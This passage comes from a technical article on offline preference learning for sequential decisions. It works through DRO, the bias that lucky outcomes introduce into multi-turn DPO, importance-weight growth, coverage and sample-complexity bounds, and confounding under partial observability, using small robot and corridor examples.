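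The result also depends on the critic's accuracy. If the critic estimates the chance of winning at 0.7 instead of 0.6, it values Risky at 7. The estimated luck is then +3 or −7, and the fit gives Risky a probability of 0.5, however many correct labels there are. With accurate values, one could skip the preference loss and multiply the reference probabilities by $e^{Q/\beta}$. For language models, normalising the result would require summing over every possible text, so the preference loss may still be a practical way to turn the values into a policy.

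Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO), by Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, avoids pairs altogether. Each data point is a prompt $x$, one response $y$ and a number $r$ that rates it, and the method fits a policy and a value function together by minimising

$$\frac12\,\mathbb E\Big[\Big(r-V(x)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big)^2\Big].$$

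A squared loss is useful here because the single prediction that minimizes it for a set of numbers is their mean. Fitted to the returns in the example, it gives 6 for Risky and 7 for Safe, and the resulting policy chooses Risky with probability 0.27. Richemond and colleagues show that dropping the value function, or replacing it with an arbitrary function, biases the policy when the responses come from another policy. In their tests on a public data set of rated responses, DRO clearly beat KTO, an earlier method for the same kind of data.

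An offline learner may not meet DRO's requirements. The guarantee that the best policy is the only solution assumes that the behaviour policy and the reference policy can produce the same responses. The ratings must also be on a scale where averages make sense. For example, if users gave a thumbs-up only to payments above 8, Risky would get 60% approval and Safe none.

The derivation also covers only single responses, with no transitions. Applying the same loss to the total log-ratio score of a long run would bring back the problem of the standard report, because the learner can fit earlier luck by adjusting the scores of later actions. Using a separate value and squared error for each step would prevent this, but the learner could then reduce its error by giving lucky and unlucky next states similar values. Ren and Xie's Bellman error includes a subtraction for this reason.

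The most direct remedy is to run the same choice several times and compare averages. If the judge in the example compares the average of $n$ Risky runs with Safe, direct fitting gives these probabilities:

| Runs averaged | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 | No luck left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of Risky | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.27 |

Two runs are enough to make Safe the preferred choice, though getting close to the exact optimum takes many more. All the runs have to start from the same state. *RTPO* (2026) explains that in online training, runs of the same task have often reached quite different states by a later turn, so comparing their returns mixes the quality of the current action with what happened before it and random events afterwards.

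With a simulator, one can restore a state and rerun from it, as Yuan and colleagues did for tool-using agents. A fixed log rarely contains enough runs from the same state. A learned transition model can generate more, but its transition probabilities must be accurate, which is uncertain when the dynamics are unknown.

*Agentic-DPO* (2026) works offline and does not use outcomes. At each state in an expert's run, it samples an alternative action from the model being trained and contrasts it with the expert's action. Luck after the action cannot affect this comparison, but the method depends on the expert's choices being good. If the expert runs were selected because they ended well, they would include lucky gambles.

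Someone who has not yet collected labels may find it easiest to ask judges to compare decisions, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried. If that works, the learner needs no margin, critic or simulator.

### How random are the benchmarks?

Few of the environments in which researchers test preference methods can reveal the problem.

| Environment | What answers the agent | Random transitions |
|---|---|---|
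| Maths with a code interpreter | The program's output | Rare |
| Software engineering | Output of commands and tests | Rare |
| WebShop | Search results from a fixed catalogue | None by design |
| ALFWorld | A rule-based text game | None by design |
| MetaWorld, MuJoCo | Simulated physics | None or almost none |
| Conversation with a user or another model | A freely worded reply | Yes |
| 2048, Connect Four with a random opponent | New tiles or the opponent's moves | Yes |

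Code can produce different outputs from run to run if it draws random numbers or sometimes hits a time limit on a busy machine. *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization* states that software tasks have deterministic transitions, but real test suites include tests that fail at random. The table's entries for WebShop and ALFWorld are based on how these simulators work. Replaying each logged sequence of actions and counting how often the response differs would be an easy way to check them. Paster and colleagues complained more broadly in 2022 that most offline benchmarks, including MuJoCo and Atari games, were deterministic or nearly so.

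Methods that tolerate luck have more support from theory than from experiments. Cho and colleagues motivate PPL partly by arguing that, when transitions are random, one cannot tell from a log of several unknown policies whether a bad outcome came from a poor policy or from bad luck. But they tested PPL in MetaWorld, where this kind of bad luck does not occur.

Multi-turn DPO has spread to conversations, where its assumption of deterministic transitions fails because a conversation partner can reply to the same message in different ways. In *DiaTool-DPO* (2025), which trains assistants that call tools, the next state contains either a tool's response or the user's next message. *SDPO* (2025), on agents for social interaction, remarks that an earlier method extended DPO to whole sessions "without rigorous proof". The extension could be proved if transitions were deterministic.

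*Training a Generally Curious Agent* (2025) leaves all text from the environment out of the loss, which makes the trajectory ratio correct but cannot remove luck from the labels, since a lucky run still counts as the preferred one. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) still uses a trajectory-level DPO loss, and the limitation it names is that one label per trajectory is coarse supervision. Liu and colleagues found that DPO scored well below online reinforcement learning on SOTOPIA. Luck in the labels could explain the gap, but so, equally, could fresh data, which GRPO had and offline DPO did not.

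### A test that varies only the luck

No published experiment seems to have varied only the amount of luck, though one would be fairly easy to run. It could start from a deterministic benchmark and make the rewards of some actions random without changing any action's expected return. In the small example, Risky would return 6 every time in the first version, 8 or 3 in the second, and 10 or 0 in the third, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 in the last two. The best policy is the same in all three versions, so any change in a method's performance must come from luck.

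For each level of luck, the experimenter would record one large log and sample pairs from it at random. A program would label the pairs twice, once by return and once by optimal advantage. Multi-turn DPO, DPO with a margin from a critic, and a two-stage method such as OPAC would then learn from the same data, with 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 labels. Each policy would run many times in the real environment so that luck in the evaluation averages out.

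Varying the number of labels separates bias from noise. If multi-turn DPO falls further behind as luck increases, and extra labels don't close the gap, the missing luck term is a practical problem as well as a flaw in the proof. The gap should disappear with labels based on the optimal advantage. For the small example with return-based labels, the algebra implies that multi-turn DPO takes Risky 27% of the time when its reward is always 6, 45% when its reward is either 8 or 3, and 57% when its reward is either 10 or 0.

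The experimenter should also ask people who know the odds to label some of the pairs, and estimate $\kappa$ from their choices. In the example, giving half credit for luck has the same effect on the labels as halving the luck. If people's $\kappa$ were 0.3, multi-turn DPO would still choose Safe more often than not, taking Risky about 35% of the time even at the highest level of luck. A developer might reasonably accept that error to avoid training a critic.

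## Long trajectories and gaps in the data

Suppose a robot has to get past 20 obstacles in a corridor, going left or right around each one. Both sides lead to the next obstacle, and in the logged runs the robot chose a side by coin toss each time. There are $2^{20}$ possible runs, about a million, so a log of 1,000 runs leaves out nearly all of them. Whether 1,000 runs are enough depends on whether a method has to compare whole runs or can combine information about single obstacles.

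### Weighting whole runs

Importance sampling works with whole runs. Let $w_i$ be the trajectory ratio of the $i$-th of $n$ logged runs, with $\pi$ in the numerator and $\mu$ in the denominator, and let $w_{i,h}$ be the product of its first $h$ action ratios. There are three common ways to estimate the expected return of $\pi$:

| Estimator | Formula | Main property |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $\frac1n\sum_i w_i R(\tau_i)$ | Correct on average, but can lie far outside the range of logged returns |
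| Self-normalised | $\sum_i w_i R(\tau_i)\big/\sum_i w_i$ | Stays within the range of logged returns, but is biased in small logs |
| Per-decision | $\frac1n\sum_i\sum_h w_{i,h}\,r_{i,h}$ | Correct on average, with less noise in the early rewards |

A preference log contains no returns or rewards, but one can weight the labels instead. Suppose each pair consists of two independent runs of $\mu$, $\tau_i$ and $\tau'_i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the judge preferred $\tau_i$ and 0 otherwise. Then

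$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{p_\pi(\tau_i)}{p_\mu(\tau_i)}\,\frac{p_{\pi'}(\tau'_i)}{p_\mu(\tau'_i)}\;y_i$$

is an unbiased estimate of how often the judge would prefer a run of $\pi$ to a run of $\pi'$. It needs no reward model and no transition model, and the judge doesn't have to follow the Bradley-Terry formula.

For example, the coin-tossing parcel robot's log lets us estimate how often the long way would beat the short way. The estimate uses only pairs with a long run first and a short run second, each with a weight of 2 × 2 = 4. If the judge compares runs by their returns, the long way beats a clean short run 27% of the time and a short run with a slip almost always, so the estimate averages 0.8 × 0.27 + 0.2 × 1 ≈ 0.42. The long way would therefore lose most comparisons even though it has the higher expected return. Choosing a policy by this win rate would repeat the mistake that multi-turn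 DPO makes with lucky outcomes.

### How the weights grow

Let $\pi$ go right around each obstacle with probability 0.9 and left with probability 0.1. Each action ratio is then 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 or 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The ratios average 1, but their mean square is

$$0.5\times1.8^2+0.5\times0.2^2=1.64.$$

The coin tosses are independent, so the mean squared weight of a run with $H$ obstacles is $1.64^H$, and the variance is $1.64^H-1$.

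The effective sample size expresses this in numbers of runs:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size is a rough guide to how many runs of $\pi$ itself would give an equally precise estimate. Four runs with weights of 5, 1, 1 and 1 count as 64/28 ≈ 2.3 runs. In a large log, it is about $n$ divided by the mean squared weight.

| Obstacles | Mean squared weight | Effective size of a log of a million runs |
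|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 610,000 |
| 5 | 11.9 | 84,000 |
| 10 | 141 | 7,100 |
| 20 | 19,800 | 50 |
| 50 | 55 billion | Far below 1 |

The weights become so uneven because the runs that $\pi$ would produce are rare in the log. With 20 obstacles, $\pi$ goes right at least 18 times in 68% of its runs. The coin-tosser does so in one run in 5,000, and each of those runs has a weight of at least 1,570. A typical logged run, with ten turns each way, has a weight of 0.00004.

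The effective sample size can be misleading in small logs, because its formula includes only the weights in the log and never gives a value below 1. A log of 1,000 runs has an 82% chance of containing no run with 18 or more right turns. In logs without such a run, the mean weight averages about 0.3 instead of 1. The remaining weights may look fairly even, so the mean weight is worth checking along with the effective sample size.

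Self-normalising keeps the estimate within the range of logged returns, but if one run has nearly all the weight, the estimate is close to that run's return. The per-decision estimator helps with early rewards, but the last reward is still multiplied by all 20 ratios. It therefore does little for a maths problem with a single reward at the end, and it cannot split a label that covers a whole run. Win rates are even harder to estimate. If both policies differ from $\mu$ as much as $\pi$ does here, the mean squared weight of a pair is about 400 million. Comparing $\pi$ with $\mu$ is easier, because only one of the two runs needs a weight.

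Small changes in policy are manageable. If $\pi$ goes right with probability 0.6, the mean squared weight is 1.04 with one obstacle, 2.2 with 20 and about 50 with 100.

### Weighting visits instead of runs

All runs pass every obstacle, whichever side they took before. To evaluate a sum of per-step rewards, the learner can therefore weight each visit by the occupancy ratio at that step:

$$\mathbb E_{\tau\sim\pi}[R(\tau)]=\sum_{h=1}^H\mathbb E_{\tau\sim\mu}\Big[\frac{d^\pi_h(s_h,a_h)}{d^\mu_h(s_h,a_h)}\,r(s_h,a_h)\Big].$$

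In the corridor this ratio is 1.8 or 0.2 at each obstacle, so its mean square stays at 1.64. A log of 1,000 runs therefore has an effective sample size of about 610 at each step, however long the corridor is. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie note in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) that researchers in off-policy evaluation have studied the problem with whole-run ratios extensively. They cite, among others, a 2018 paper by Liu and co-authors and a 2019 paper by Nachum and co-authors.

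The occupancy ratio depends on the transition dynamics, so the learner has to estimate it. A flow equation makes this possible. The probability of being in state $s'$ at the next step is the total probability of all the ways to get there:

$$d^\pi_{h+1}(s')=\sum_{s,a}d^\pi_h(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a),$$

where $d^\pi_h(s)$ is the probability that a run of $\pi$ is in $s$ at step $h$. Let $\omega_h(s)=d^\pi_h(s)/d^\mu_h(s)$. Replacing $d^\pi_h(s)$ with $\omega_h(s)\,d^\mu_h(s)$, and multiplying and dividing by $\mu(a\mid s)$, gives

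$$\omega_{h+1}(s')\,d^\mu_{h+1}(s')=\sum_{s,a}\underbrace{d^\mu_h(s)\,\mu(a\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a)}_{\text{frequency of }(s,a,s')\text{ in the log}}\;\omega_h(s)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\mu(a\mid s)}.$$

Dividing by $d^\mu_{h+1}(s')$ turns the right-hand side into an average over the logged arrivals in $s'$:

$$\omega_{h+1}(s')=\mathbb E_\mu\Big[\omega_h(s_h)\,\frac{\pi(a_h\mid s_h)}{\mu(a_h\mid s_h)}\,\Big|\,s_{h+1}=s'\Big].$$

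Both policies start in the same state, so $\omega_1=1$, and the learner can work forwards from there.

The parcel robot's occupancy ratio of 1.09 in the hall was an average of this kind. A different slip probability changes the ratio only by changing how many of the logged arrivals came by each route. The transition probabilities no longer cancel, but the learner doesn't have to know them, because the logged transitions already occur in the right proportions.

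When there are too many states to count arrivals, the learner can fit a function instead. Writing $\omega_h(s,a)$ for the ratio of state-action pairs, the flow equation implies

$$\mathbb E_\mu\big[\omega_{h+1}(s_{h+1},a_{h+1})\,g(s_{h+1},a_{h+1})\big]=\mathbb E_\mu\Big[\omega_h(s_h,a_h)\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s_{h+1})\,g(s_{h+1},a')\Big]$$

for every test function $g$, and one can look for a function $\omega$ that satisfies this for many choices of $g$. The probabilities of $\mu$ don't appear, so this version also works when the behaviour policy is unknown.

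An error in the visit weights at one step carries over to the next, and states with few logged arrivals get poor estimates. The weights apply only to single-step rewards, so a learner with preference labels has to estimate those rewards first. For language agents, whose state is the whole history, the occupancy ratio is again the product of all the action ratios so far, so weighting visits offers no advantage.

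### What a log-ratio loss leaves open

Direct fitting avoids exploding weights because the logarithm turns the product into a sum. With the coin-tosser as the reference policy and $\beta=0.1$, a run with 20 right turns has a weight of about 127,000 but a log-ratio score of only $0.1\times20\times\log1.8\approx1.2$. The slope of the logistic loss with respect to the score difference also never exceeds 1 in magnitude, so one pair cannot dominate the fit the way one run can dominate a weighted average.

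The drawback of this stability is that the loss doesn't correct for the difference between the logged behavior and what $\pi$ would do. It measures how well the policy fits the logged pairs, weighted by how often they appear in the log. An action that no logged run contains does not appear in the loss.

CPL's basic loss had this problem in the example with three actions, and adding a reference policy doesn't solve it. If $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ gives each action a probability of one third, its DPO loss is the same as that of a policy with probabilities 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9, where nobody compared the last action. The original objective would distinguish the two policies because it penalizes KL divergence from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which is 0 for the first and 0.70 for the second. But the derivation replaces that penalty with a formula for the optimal policy, and labels for two actions cannot determine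 the optimal probability of the third.

Such gaps matter more in long trajectories. If a policy gives unlogged actions a total probability of 5% at every step, its chance of never taking one is 36% over 20 steps and 0.6% over 100 steps. Taking one may also lead to a state that the log doesn't contain.

One remedy is to add the KL penalty back as a separate term, averaged over the logged states. The learner can compute it without the environment because it involves only the action probabilities of $\pi$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. For text, the learner would have to estimate the penalty by sampling from $\pi$. The penalty would discourage the policy from leaving the data, but it would not show whether an unlogged action is good.

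### How much the log has to cover

Theoretical guarantees express gaps in the data through concentrability, which bounds how much more often a target policy does something than the log does. There is a version for whole trajectories and one for state-action pairs:

$$C_{\text{traj}}(\pi)=\max_\tau\frac{p_\pi(\tau)}{p_\mu(\tau)},\qquad C_{\text{sa}}(\pi)=\max_{h,s,a}\frac{d^\pi_h(s,a)}{d^\mu_h(s,a)}.$$

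For a policy that always goes right in the corridor, $C_{\text{sa}}$ is 2 and $C_{\text{traj}}$ is $2^{20}$. Jia and colleagues show that $C_{\text{sa}}$ never exceeds $C_{\text{traj}}$. An occupancy measure sums the probabilities of all the trajectories through a state-action pair, and a ratio of two sums cannot exceed the largest ratio between their corresponding terms.

All-policy coverage requires the bound to hold for every policy the learner might choose, while single-policy coverage requires it only for the policy the learner is trying to match, such as the optimal one. The pessimistic methods of Zhan and colleagues and of Ren and Xie need only single-policy coverage because they avoid policies whose value the data leave uncertain.

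Zhan and colleagues measure coverage by how badly a wrong reward could mislead the learner. For a candidate reward $r$, let $e(\tau)$ be the true return minus the return under $r$. With a log in which both runs of each pair come from $\mu$, and with $\mu$ also as the fixed distribution $\nu$ in their objective, their coefficient is

$$C_r=\max\left\{0,\;\sup_r\frac{\mathbb E_{\tau\sim\pi}[e(\tau)]-\mathbb E_{\tau\sim\mu}[e(\tau)]}{\sqrt{\mathbb E_{\tau,\tau'\sim\mu}\big[(e(\tau)-e(\tau'))^2\big]}}\right\}.$$

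The numerator of $C_r$ is the error that affects the decision, and the denominator is the error that the labels can reveal. The number of trajectory pairs needed to get within $\epsilon$ of the target policy's value grows with $C_r^2/\epsilon^2$. If the transitions are unknown, the error bound has a second term, which depends only on coverage of state-action pairs. Estimating the dynamics therefore never requires coverage of whole runs, even when estimating the reward does.

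Zhan and colleagues prove that $C_r^2\le C_{\text{traj}}$, and that the two can be about equal if the reward may be any function of the whole run. They also prove that good state-action coverage is not always enough, even when the reward is a sum of per-step rewards. Their example amounts to a corridor with two obstacles and a log that contains only left-right and right-left runs. In one possible world each right turn earns 1, and in another each left turn does. Every logged run has a return of 1 in both worlds, so the labels are random and can't reveal which world is the true one.

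If the two kinds of run are equally common, the log contains both turns equally often at each obstacle, and $C_{\text{sa}}$ is 2 for the best policy in either world. The best policy is to turn right twice in one world and left twice in the other, for a return of 2 in each case. But any policy's expected returns in the two worlds add up to 2, so in at least one world its expected return is at least 1 below the best, however many labels there are.

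Another of their lower bounds shows that, with $n$ pairs, the error can be as large as $\sqrt{(C_{\text{traj}}-1)/n}$, up to a constant. They conclude that trajectory coverage is essential unless one makes further assumptions.

### Why single steps can be enough

Jia and colleagues found assumptions under which state-action coverage suffices. They fit a per-step reward to the totals of whole runs, and show that its error for a new policy depends on $C_{\text{sa}}$ instead of $C_{\text{traj}}$. Their main tool is an inequality that Yuan, Chen and colleagues later improved in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025). In Ren and Xie's version, for any function $g(s,a)$ and $G(\tau)=\sum_h g(s_h,a_h)$,

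$$\big(\mathbb E_{\tau\sim\pi}[G(\tau)]\big)^2\le H\,C_{\text{sa}}(\pi)\;\mathbb E_{\tau\sim\mu}\big[G(\tau)^2\big].$$

If $g$ is the error in the estimated reward at each step, the left-hand side is the error in the new policy's value. The right-hand side contains the squared error in the estimated total reward of a trajectory, which the labels can reveal.

One can prove this with the decomposition of the return from the previous section. Treat $g$ as a reward, and let $Q_h$, $V_h$ and $A_h=Q_h-V_h$ be the values and advantages of $\mu$ for that reward. Then

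$$G(\tau)=Q_1(s_1,a_1)+\sum_{h=2}^H A_h(s_h,a_h)+\text{luck}.$$

In runs of $\mu$, each advantage averages zero given everything that came before it, and so does each contribution to the luck. All the cross terms therefore vanish when we square the sum:

$$\mathbb E_\mu[G^2]=\mathbb E_\mu[Q_1^2]+\sum_{h=2}^H\mathbb E_\mu[A_h^2]+\mathbb E_\mu[\text{luck}^2].$$

The luck still averages zero in runs of $\pi$, so $\mathbb E_\pi[G]=\mathbb E_\pi[Q_1]+\sum_{h\ge2}\mathbb E_\pi[A_h]$. Each of these $H$ terms is at most $\sqrt{C_{\text{sa}}}$ times its root mean square under $\mu$, because $\pi$ visits no state-action pair more than $C_{\text{sa}}$ times as often as $\mu$ does. The square of a sum of $H$ terms is at most $H$ times the sum of their squares, and the inequality follows.

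The proof works only if $\mu$ chooses each action from the current state alone. In the two-obstacle log of Zhan and colleagues, the second turn is always the opposite of the first, so no single policy that depends only on the current obstacle could have produced it. Let $g$ be 1 for a right turn and −1 for a left turn. Then $G$ is 0 in every logged run, but $G$ would be 2 for a policy that always goes right. Given the first turn, the advantage at the second obstacle does not average to zero, and the cross terms cancel the squares.

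Ren and Xie's positive result is consistent with the negative one because they assume that every logged run is drawn independently from one such policy. If the log came from a policy that chose each turn by tossing a fair coin, a quarter of the runs would have two right turns and a quarter would have two left turns. A judge who goes by returns would prefer two right turns to two left turns 88% of the time in the world where right turns earn 1, but only 12% of the time in the world where left turns earn 1. A few dozen labels would normally be enough to distinguish the worlds.

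In the 20-obstacle corridor, $C_r^2$ for the policy that always goes right is 10 if the reward is a sum over steps, but about 524,000 if the reward can be any function of the whole run. In general, the inequality implies that $C_r^2\le H\,C_{\text{sa}}/2$ when rewards are summed over steps and $\mu$ chooses actions based on the current state. The reward-learning part of Zhan and colleagues' guarantee therefore also avoids exponential growth in this case.

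Pooled logs can easily break the assumption about $\mu$. Suppose one operator always sends the robot left then right, and another always right then left. Each operator follows a simple policy, but their combined log is the uninformative one. Adding the operator's name to the state would make the assumption true again. It would also make $C_{\text{sa}}$ infinite, since neither operator ever turned right twice. The bound would then reflect the gap in the data. One can detect this problem by testing whether earlier actions help predict the next one given the state.

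When a language agent's state is its history, the assumption about $\mu$ is less of a problem because the state includes all earlier actions. But the occupancy ratio at the last step then equals the trajectory ratio, so $C_{\text{sa}}=C_{\text{traj}}$. Jia and colleagues say that the amount of data DPO needs grows with $C_{\text{sa}}$ rather than $C_{\text{traj}}$, which could be an exponential improvement in other settings but is no improvement for these agents. They have to rely on generalisation instead. If a reward model treats similar histories alike, few candidate rewards can fit the log and still be badly wrong elsewhere, so $C_r$ may be moderate even when $C_{\text{traj}}$ is enormous.

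### The number of trajectories

Ren and Xie prove that, for rewards between 0 and 1 at each step and a numerical label for each run, OPAC needs on the order of

$$\frac{H^4\,C_{\text{sa}}(\pi^*)}{\epsilon^2}$$

trajectories to get within $\epsilon$ of the optimal policy $\pi^*$. This leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, and assumes that the available rewards and critics can represent what they need to. In the corridor, with $C_{\text{sa}}=2$ and $\epsilon$ set to a tenth of the maximum return, the formula gives 80,000. The missing constants make that number meaningless as a budget, but the growth rate is useful. If the corridor were twice as long, the same relative accuracy would take 4 times as many runs, whereas $C_{\text{traj}}$ would rise from a million to a trillion.

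They also prove that any method needs on the order of $H^4/\epsilon^2$ trajectories in some problems. These problems have deterministic transitions, two actions and one state per step, so neither exploration nor the dynamics cause the difficulty. A rough calculation explains the fourth power. Suppose a trajectory with return $R$ gets the label $H$ with probability $R/H$ and the label 0 otherwise. The label equals $R$ on average, but its noise can be of order $H$. After $n$ trajectories, the learner can estimate each action's value to within about $H/\sqrt n$, and the errors over $H$ steps add up to $H^2/\sqrt n$. Setting this equal to $\epsilon$ gives $n=H^4/\epsilon^2$.

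With a reward recorded at every step, the corresponding lower bound is $H^3/\epsilon^2$, which Ren and Xie take from earlier work. Giving one label per run instead of one per step thus raises the lower bound by a factor of $H$. Ren and Xie say that their bounds also match in how they depend on coverage, but their lower bound covers only problems with $C_{\text{sa}}\le2$, so it doesn't show that the number of runs must grow with $C_{\text{sa}}$. Their lower bound is also for numerical labels, and they give none for preferences.

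Jia and colleagues' bound for learning the reward grows faster. They scale returns to lie between 0 and 1, and on Ren and Xie's scale their bound becomes $H^5C_{\text{sa}}/\epsilon^2$ trajectories. Their main theorem on the learned policy also assumes all-policy coverage, though they treat the single-policy case in an appendix.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues use the improved inequality to justify a training method for language models that needs neither a critic nor importance weights. They report that it consistently beats standard policy-based methods such as GRPO on maths benchmarks. The method learns from numerical rewards, so someone with only preference labels would first have to estimate a reward.

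### The price of a decisive judge

For preference labels, Ren and Xie's bound has the same form, multiplied by what they call preference-model constants. These depend on $H$ and on the scale $\gamma$ by which the judge multiplies return differences. The largest of them multiplies the number of trajectories by

$$1+\frac1\alpha,\qquad \alpha=\frac{\gamma^2}{2}\min_{|x|\le H}\sigma(\gamma x)\big(1-\sigma(\gamma x)\big).$$

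The minimum is at the largest possible difference in returns, where the logistic curve is flattest. When $\gamma H$ is large, the factor is about $2e^{\gamma H}/\gamma^2$.

| Steps | Factor with $\gamma=1$ | Factor with $\gamma=1/H$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 300 | 260 |
| 10 | 44,000 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 970 million | 4,100 |

The bound for preferences is therefore polynomial in $H$ only if judges become less sensitive to each point of return as trajectories get longer. Even then, the number of trajectories grows with $H^6$ instead of $H^4$, because the factor is about $10H^2$ with $\gamma=1/H$ and no choice of $\gamma$ makes it smaller than about $4.6H^2$.

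Zhan and colleagues' guarantee has a similar factor, which grows like $e^{2r_{\max}}$ for returns between 0 and $r_{\max}$. With returns of up to 10, this factor is about 485 million, compared with 44,000 for Ren and Xie at $\gamma=1$.

A judge who compares returns of 20 and 0 chooses the worse run only about once in 500 million comparisons. As with the parcel robot, labels this close to unanimous give little information about how large the difference in returns is. But the bounds assume the worst case, and many logged pairs will have returns that differ by only 1 or 2. Labels for those pairs give much more information about the size of the rewards. A learner in a deterministic environment may also need only to rank the runs, and large differences are the easiest to rank.

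Judging single decisions avoids much of this. Zhan and colleagues show that when a judge compares two actions in the same state by their optimal advantages, the amount of data needed depends on the largest advantage instead of the largest return. If no action is more than 2 worse than the best one, the judge prefers the worse action 12% of the time even in the clearest comparison, so the labels still contain information about how much the actions differ.

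Coverage is also easier to achieve in this setting. The log must cover the states that the optimal policy visits. In those states, one of the two compared actions must sometimes be the best, and the other must range over all the actions. Whoever collects the labels can often meet the last condition by choosing which alternatives to show. The guarantee also assumes that near-ties for the best action are rare.

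### All-or-nothing tasks

Ren and Xie show that the polynomial bound fails if the return is not a sum. Suppose a run succeeds only if every step is right, as with a combination lock, and the log records only success or failure. Any learner may then need on the order of $2^H$ runs, even with deterministic transitions and $C_{\text{sa}}\le2$. With 20 steps and 100,000 runs, the learned policy's probability of success is at least 0.2 below the best on average in the hardest case. Getting the shortfall below 1/8 takes more than 260,000 runs. Someone choosing each step by coin toss would open such a lock about once in a million attempts, and there is very little to learn from a failure about which step was wrong. Preferences between runs wouldn't help much, because nearly every pair would be two failures.

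The bound is still exponential in $H$ if the state is redefined to also record whether every step so far has been right. Success then becomes an ordinary reward at the last step, and the return is a sum again. But the coin-tosser is still on track after $h$ steps with probability only $2^{-h}$, while the optimal policy always is, so $C_{\text{sa}}$ rises to $2^H$.

A maths problem with many steps resembles the lock when one mistake spoils the answer. The difficulty depends largely on how often the behaviour policy succeeds. Xiong and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter Gemma model solved 46% of the harder problems before preference training, so successful runs were common in its data. A model that solved one problem in a million would be much closer to Ren and Xie's worst case.

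## Partial observation and hidden causes

Logs often leave out something that affected the run. A parcel robot's log may record its route but not whether the floor was wet, and a patient's record may omit what the doctor noticed at the bedside. The trajectory ratio is still correct if the policy that produced the log did not act on the missing information. If it did, the ratio can be badly wrong, and collecting more runs of the same kind doesn't help.

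### Histories and beliefs

In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the log contains not the state $s_h$ but an observation $x_h$, which appears with probability $O(x_h\mid s_h)$. When an agent chooses its action at step $h$, it can use the history

$$\ell_h=(x_1,a_1,x_2,a_2,\dots,a_{h-1},x_h).$$

A memoryless policy uses only the latest observation, $x_h$.

The belief state $b_h(s)$ is the probability of each hidden state given the history. Bayes' rule turns one belief into the next:

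$$b_{h+1}(s')=\frac{O(x_{h+1}\mid s')\sum_s P(s'\mid s,a_h)\,b_h(s)}{\sum_{\bar s}O(x_{h+1}\mid\bar s)\sum_s P(\bar s\mid s,a_h)\,b_h(s)}.$$

The sum in the numerator predicts where the last action leads, and the factor in front corrects that prediction using the new observation. The belief contains everything in the history that helps predict the future.

For example, suppose the floor on the short way is wet in 20% of runs, and the robot slips if and only if it is wet. The overall chance of a slip is still 0.2. A sensor at the doorway reads "damp" on 90% of wet floors and 30% of dry ones. After a damp reading, the probability that the floor is wet is $0.18/(0.18+0.24)\approx0.43$, so the short way is worth 5.7 and the robot should take the long way, which is worth 9. Without a damp reading, that probability is 0.03 and the short way is worth 9.7. A robot that follows the sensor earns about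 9.4 on average.

Two histories can end in the same observation but lead to different beliefs. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026) point out in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* that a reward model based only on the latest observation must then treat different situations as the same.

### Why the unknown probabilities still cancel

Let $\ell$ be the complete record of a run, with all its observations and actions. Many sequences of hidden states could have produced it, so its probability is a sum over all of them:

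$$p_\pi(\ell)=\sum_{s_1,\dots,s_H}\rho(s_1)\prod_{h=1}^{H}O(x_h\mid s_h)\,\pi(a_h\mid\ell_h)\prod_{h=1}^{H-1}P(s_{h+1}\mid s_h,a_h).$$

The action probabilities depend only on the record, which is the same in every term, so we can take them out of the sum:

$$p_\pi(\ell)=\Big[\prod_{h=1}^{H}\pi(a_h\mid\ell_h)\Big]\underbrace{\sum_{s_1,\dots,s_H}\rho(s_1)\prod_{h=1}^{H}O(x_h\mid s_h)\prod_{h=1}^{H-1}P(s_{h+1}\mid s_h,a_h)}_{\text{the same for every policy}}.$$

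Dividing by the same expression for $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ leaves

$$\frac{p_\pi(\ell)}{p_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(\ell)}=\prod_{h=1}^{H}\frac{\pi(a_h\mid\ell_h)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_h\mid\ell_h)}.$$

The unknown probabilities cancel whatever the hidden states were, as Shelton showed.

The proof covers memoryless policies because $\pi(a_h\mid x_h)$ is a function of the history that ignores everything except the last entry. It also covers policies that act on beliefs, since the agent computes its beliefs from the history. If the agent computes them with a wrong model, it may act badly, but the ratio remains correct.

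### When the behaviour policy saw more than the log

If the behaviour policy used the hidden state, the data are confounded, and the probabilities $\mu(a_h\mid s_h)$ differ from term to term and have to stay inside the sum. Several works, including *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022), set up the problem in the same way. They split the state into an observed and an unobserved part, let the behaviour policy use both, and evaluate a policy that uses only the observed part.

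The smallest example has a hidden bit that is 0 or 1 with equal chance. The agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives 1 if its choice matches the bit. A human operator can see the bit and always copies it, but the log contains only the choice and the payment. The operator chooses each number half the time, so the learner estimates $\mu$ as a fair coin. To evaluate "always choose 1", it gives runs with a 1 the weight $1/0.5=2$ and the others the weight 0. The estimate is

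$$0.5\times2\times1+0.5\times0\times1=1.$$

The true value is 0.5 because an agent that cannot see the bit matches it half the time. A larger log gives the same estimate with more confidence. The weights also average exactly 1, so the check that exposed missing behaviour in earlier examples detects no problem here.

In a confounded log, an action carries information about the hidden state, which changes how the environment appears to respond. Suppose the parcel robot's operator looks at the floor and chooses the short way only when it is dry. Every short run in the log then ends in the hall, although a robot that always went short would slip in 20% of runs. The floor behaves the same way for both, but the probability that a short run reaches the hall, given what the log records, is 1 for the operator and 0.8 for the robot that always goes short, so the two probabilities no longer cancel.

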